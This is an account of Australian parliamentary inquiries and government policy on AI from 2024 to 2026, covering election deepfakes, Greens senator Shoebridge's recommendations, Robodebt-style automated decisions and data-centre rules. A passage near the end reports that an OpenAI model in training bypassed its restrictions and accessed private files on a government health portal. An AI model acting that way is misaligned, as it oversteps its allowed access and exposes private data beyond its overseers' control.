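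The interim report had majority support, although AAP reported that it had "failed to secure the endorsement of a majority", with four of the six senators clashing over it. AAP was right that there was little enthusiasm for the recommendations. Only the two Labor members, Sheldon and Lisa Darmanin, attached no criticisms. But a senator can vote for a report and still criticise it. AAP called Shoebridge's statement a dissent, while Parliament lists his and Pocock's as additional comments and only the Coalition's as a dissent. In its final report, the committee called the earlier one its "majority interim report", meaning the text it had adopted.

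### The American and Australian elections

On 1 November, four days before the American vote, Shoebridge repeated his warning, saying in Muscat (2024), *Artificial Intelligence*, that anyone watching the United States could see "what will happen in Australia next May". Later that month, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence found in *Chapter 1* of its final report that AI did not appear to have significantly affected the American campaign or its result. Some of the most notable disinformation, including fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats, had not used AI. The committee endorsed its interim recommendations again and did not add a ban before the 2025 election.

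Later in 2024 the government introduced the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill, which would have gone further than the voluntary codes. It would have prohibited inaccurate and misleading electoral communications and required a label on material altered with digital technology, including AI. The bill lapsed when Parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election, so deepfakes remained legal in that campaign under the same conditions Rogers had described a year earlier.

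Information Age reported that Labor and the Coalition had each published deepfakes of their opponents, though there were very few and they did not seem to break electoral law or the platforms' rules. The AEC now warned that too much attention to the danger could damage trust in democracy. It knew of few cases in the 2024 elections around the world where AI had "genuinely fooled a voter". But in an Adobe survey of 1,010 Australians in March 2025, cited by Roth and Gotsis, 69 per cent were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the coming election. The survey measured worry rather than harm, and Adobe promotes its own system for labelling content.

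After the vote, the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of government agencies, concluded that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. It also found no foreign interference, according to AAP's *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election*. Nobody has shown that deepfakes changed the result in any seat.

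The taskforce's finding does not quite settle the argument, because Shoebridge's ban concerned candidates' reputations, which a fake video can damage even when an election runs smoothly. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment in which fake scandal videos substantially damaged innocent politicians' reputations, though fact-checking could greatly reduce or even remove the damage. They also note that effects on real votes are very hard to measure. A ban is still reasonable as a precaution, but the 2025 election showed no sign of the emergency Shoebridge had predicted.

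### State bans and the government's response

South Australia and New South Wales have since legislated bans. South Australia's took effect in time for its March 2026 election, according to the South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms* (2025). According to Electoral Commission SA, it allows artificially generated election advertisements only if they carry a clear label and the people shown have consented, with fines of up to $5,000 for individuals and $10,000 for organisations. The New South Wales ban runs from the issue of the writ until 6 pm on polling day, and written consent from the person shown is a defence. An individual who breaks it can face six months in prison. The timing and the consent rule are close to Shoebridge's, but the NSW government pointed to South Australia's law when it introduced its own, and there is no evidence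 that either state took the idea from him.

In Part 7 of its response to the committee, dated 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) accepted that AI disinformation threatened elections but did not commit to a ban. It mentioned introducing the 2024 bill but not that parliament hadn't passed it. It also cited the AEC's expanded "Stop and Consider" campaign and a planned national media literacy strategy. Part 7 covers all five interim recommendations and one of Pocock's, but not Shoebridge's proposed ban, which he had described in his comments but not listed as a numbered recommendation.

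The government said it would consider changes to electoral law after the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters finished its inquiry into the 2025 election. The committee tabled an interim report with 13 recommendations in June 2026. The University of Melbourne's student union reported that the committee recommended new laws for stricter policing of polling booths and found that campaigners' behaviour there in 2025 had eroded democratic norms.

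## The final report, the Greens' four recommendations and what became of them, November 2024 to 2026

The Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024) contains the committee's 13 recommendations. The first three call for the economy-wide act on high-risk AI that the government had listed as Option 3. Under these recommendations, the act would define high risk by general principles and include a non-exhaustive list of examples that names general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

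The third recommendation would have had the broadest scope. The government had suggested covering only advanced general-purpose models, but the committee set no capability threshold, so its recommendation, read literally, covered small ones too.

Recommendations 8 to 10 deal with creative work. Recommendations 8 and 10 propose only more consultation, including on how to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. Under Recommendation 9, which is firmer, the government would require developers to disclose which copyrighted works they train on, and to license and pay for them.

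In recommendations 11 and 12, the committee said people should have a right to ask how a largely automated decision was made if it had a legal or similarly serious effect on them. It also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor them, as the royal commission into the Robodebt welfare scheme had proposed.

Of the other five recommendations, one covers support for Australian AI development, three cover work, and one covers the growth of data centres. Recommendation 5, one of the three on work, also concerns binding rules because it would classify any AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk.

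### Shoebridge's criticism

In his additional comments, Shoebridge praised the inquiry but found it "a little disappointing" that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy. He wanted one that would bring Australian regulation into line with places such as the UK, Europe and California. He also thought the focus on high-risk AI had left more mainstream uses without enough attention. He wrote that many of those uses were positive but none was free of risk.

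The comparison was only partly fair in November 2024, because Australia was behind the UK on strategy but not on binding law. The UK had published a national AI strategy in 2021, but it had no general AI law and relied on existing regulators to apply non-binding principles. Its new Labour government had promised rules for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill.

The European Union had its AI Act, although none of the main duties applied yet. The act has the focus on high-risk uses that Shoebridge criticised, but it does more about everyday AI than his comments might suggest. For example, it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The committee's first recommendation would have moved Australia closer to the EU's approach than the UK was.

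California had instead passed many narrow laws. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on election deepfakes, training data and digital copies of performers, and vetoed a broad safety bill for the largest models. Shoebridge could reasonably say California was ahead of Australia, but the state had no overarching scheme for Australia to copy.

In his point about mainstream uses, he also overlooks the committee's third recommendation. An ordinary customer-service chatbot might not be a high-risk use, but the recommendation would have put the language model inside it on the high-risk list.

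The comparison has since become less favourable to Australia. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, though in November the European Commission proposed delaying many of the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The UK had still not introduced a general AI bill by early 2026.

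### The four recommendations

Shoebridge's first recommendation was that the government begin consulting on a national AI strategy. The strategy would cover Australia's own capacity to build "human-centric" AI, investment, the move to an AI-enabled economy and workforce, and environmental goals. The committee had treated these subjects separately and proposed nothing to connect them. But his recommendation had no deadline or budget, and a government could meet it just by opening a consultation.

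The second was about old contracts. Many witnesses had told the committee that companies were reinterpreting contracts, some older than generative AI, as permission to train models on creative work or to copy a person's voice. Suppose a voice actor signed a contract in 2015 that let a producer use her recordings in any future medium. A rule requiring AI developers to obtain a licence would not protect her if the producer held the rights and sold the licence. Shoebridge was right to point out that the committee's copyright recommendations left this gap.

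His remedy was weak, though, because the "regulatory guidance" he asked for can explain the law on unfair contracts but cannot cancel a valid clause. California had gone further for performers two months earlier, with a law that made some vague clauses on digital replicas unenforceable if the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate the deal. That law applied to new performances from January 2025 and did not deal with training on text.

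The third recommendation would allow automated decision-making without human intervention only where the people affected were "better off". Shoebridge supported the committee's proposals on automated decisions but thought that, after Robodebt, the public also needed an assurance that automation would be in their interest.

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what the test would add. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. In a simplified example, a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives a benefit for the next 13. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She earns nothing while she is on it, so she owes nothing.

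Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 every fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been $425 lower, which is half of the $850 above the threshold. The computer therefore calculates a debt of $5,525 over 13 fortnights.

A demand for that money would leave her worse off, so under Shoebridge's rule the computer could not send it alone. An official would have to review the case first, and checking her payslips would reveal the mistake. The committee's right to an explanation would have helped her only after the decision. But Shoebridge's rule doesn't specify what the official must do. An official who simply approved the average would produce the same false debt, and the method was unlawful whoever applied it.

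The wording also leaves open what "better off" is measured against. If a computer grants someone $400 when the law entitles her to $600, she is better off than with nothing but worse off than she should be. A literal reading would also require a person to approve every tax bill, since even a correct one leaves the taxpayer poorer. The rule would work best if the computer could pay people automatically but staff had to review refusals, cuts and debts. That would cost money and slow down some correct decisions, which may be acceptable after Robodebt.

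The fourth recommendation was the most detailed. The committee had asked for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to AI infrastructure, with growth that was sustainable and in the national interest. Shoebridge wanted a roadmap with new building standards for data centres, incentives to use renewable energy, more efficient code, and recycling of water and hardware. He also wanted reporting on environmental effects over a data centre's whole life, and benchmarks for energy and water use, though he did not propose a cap on either.

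### The other senators' statements

McGrath and Reynolds thought an AI act should be a "last resort", used only to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not close. They cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology lobby group DIGI, all of which had pointed to rules that already covered many uses of AI. They argued that a new act would burden business at a time when Australia's productivity was barely growing, and quoted forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy.

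They opposed recommendation 5 outright, because not every use of AI at work is dangerous. They also thought that a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough. The second argument is less convincing for general-purpose models. A test based on use is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses, and naming such models in the law would settle whether they count as high-risk.

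The two senators, however, called the government's inaction a "disgrace" and quoted its own admission in January 2024 that existing laws fell short. They also supported further work on paying creators and a coordinated approach to data centres.

Shoebridge's comments contain nothing specific about catastrophic risk or frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, but the inquiry did cover the subject. *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024) reported that the committee warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI whose capabilities people do not fully understand. Shoebridge had also questioned two AI safety groups in August.

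Pocock quoted Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors on the need for an institute to study "frontier safety risks with next generation models", separate from the National AI Centre, whose job was to promote adoption. He took up the proposal, recommending that the next federal budget fund a safety centre. He also supported all 13 of the committee's recommendations and wanted the government to introduce its guardrails law in the next sitting period. His requests on safety and binding rules were more definite than Shoebridge's.

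### The government's answer

The government did not introduce that law. On 2 December 2025 it released a National AI Plan with three goals: to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. In the chapter on the third goal, *Keep Australians safe*, it promised to "introduce targeted laws where needed". A safety institute would help find gaps in the law.

The Australian Government formally responded to the committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report, though the Senate expects responses within three months. The government wrote that established laws, from privacy and consumer law to workplace safety, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In *From patchwork to playbook*, the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) treated a single framework for the whole economy as ruled out by August. Labor had led the committee that recommended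 an AI act, but the Labor government ended up close to the Coalition's position.

The AI Safety Institute got A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and will get A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Its job is to test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies abroad, but it is not itself a regulator. The institute was close to what Pocock had asked for, although the government announced it in November 2025, too late for the budget he had in mind.

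The government answered the recommendations by theme instead of one by one. Shoebridge's four fared as follows:

| Shoebridge's request | What the government offered in April 2026 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | The National AI Plan, with support for research, business and training | Priority for environmental goals |
| Guidance on old creative contracts | Talks on licensing, the copyright status of AI-made material, and a possible small claims forum | Contracts already signed |
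| Automation only where people are better off | A future legal framework for automated decisions in government services | The "better off" test |
| An environmental roadmap for AI | Voluntary principles for data centres, drawn up with the states | New building standards, life-cycle reporting and benchmarks |

The first request came closest to being met, since Australia now has a national plan. But part of the government's answer on work was already dated, because it cited an analysis based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The analysis, by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, put only 4 per cent of the workforce in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected the largest effects on jobs to be at least a decade away.

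On automated decisions, the government wrote that it wanted to "benefit the Australian community". That is a looser standard than Shoebridge's, because a scheme that recovers public money can benefit the community while harming the people it bills. The government was still considering the committee's recommendation for a right to an explanation. Under a smaller change, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions.

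In the part of its response on safety and regulation, the government answered two of Pocock's recommendations and none of Shoebridge's. Shoebridge had made no recommendation on either subject, so the government did not have to explain to him why it had dropped the AI act.

### New rules in 2026

The government went further in July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. Large data centres would be legally required to pay for their own new power supply and the full cost of their grid connection, use less power when the grid was strained, and be as water-efficient as possible.

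These duties would be stronger than the incentives and benchmarks in Shoebridge's fourth recommendation, but narrower. The announcement did not require the new power to be renewable or mention recycling hardware. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, he gave no details of how that would work. The promise would help the voice actor with the 2015 contract only if she, not the producer, kept control.

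A week later, ministers listed further priorities, including a framework for the government's own automated decisions (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*). That promise was therefore still unfulfilled three months after the response.

Shoebridge became the Greens' spokesperson on AI on 7 September. In the party's announcement, he called for an AI act and a minister for AI (Australian Greens, 2026). This was clearer than his 2024 call for a strategy. He became party leader at the end of the month, after Larissa Waters stepped down because of ill health (Michael West Media, *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down*, 2026).

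By then a security breach had changed the debate. In June an OpenAI model in training had bypassed its restrictions and accessed private files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The plan revived part of what the Senate committee had wanted in 2024, but for far fewer organisations. The committee's act would have placed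 duties on hospitals and employers that used high-risk AI, whereas the new plan is aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models. The breach is a much more likely cause of the new plan than the committee's report, which the government had answered seven months earlier without proposing a regulator.

### The Joint Select Committee on AI

Parliament began another inquiry on 20 August 2026, when both houses created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for what they called the opposition's initiative. In March 2024, Labor and the Greens had voted down a Coalition motion for such a committee. Jo Briskey of Labor chaired the new committee, with the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as her deputy.

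There is no evidence that Shoebridge was a member of the committee. He did not mention it when he became AI spokesperson, 18 days after parliament created it. GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on a campaigning website, described the committee as dominated by Labor and the Coalition, with Kate Chaney as its only independent. That does not rule out a Greens member, who would not count as an independent. The petition is also a weak source on membership, because Pocock, another independent, later wrote a dissenting report.

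The phrase "stitch up" in the petition's title referred to the author's suspicion that the two major parties had already settled the findings. The petition offered no direct evidence of this. Its better argument was that the public had only 16 working days to make submissions on 14 subjects.

In October, when the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice, Pocock raised a more concrete concern, that the government was using the committee "to serve a political purpose". AAP saw a copy of the letter on which a senior adviser in the prime minister's office had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee worked independently, and Briskey said its members had agreed on the letter, but that does not explain why the office receiving the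 advice had marked it up first.

The letter asked for some strict measures. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

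Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought the committee had been too gentle with Kwon. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that Duniam then demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied harder questions himself.

The committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee backed the safety regulator Albanese had already announced. The committee also called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and a way to pay creators whose work trains AI, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported more data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia,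 under national standards for energy and water.

Pocock's dissent was 69 pages long. According to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he accused Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He proposed a 5 per cent levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on new approvals until strict rules were in place, including a ban on gas as a main source of power. In 2024 he had wanted an urgent bill to strengthen copyright law, but he now asked the government to enforce the existing law unchanged because he feared any change would suit the technology companies.
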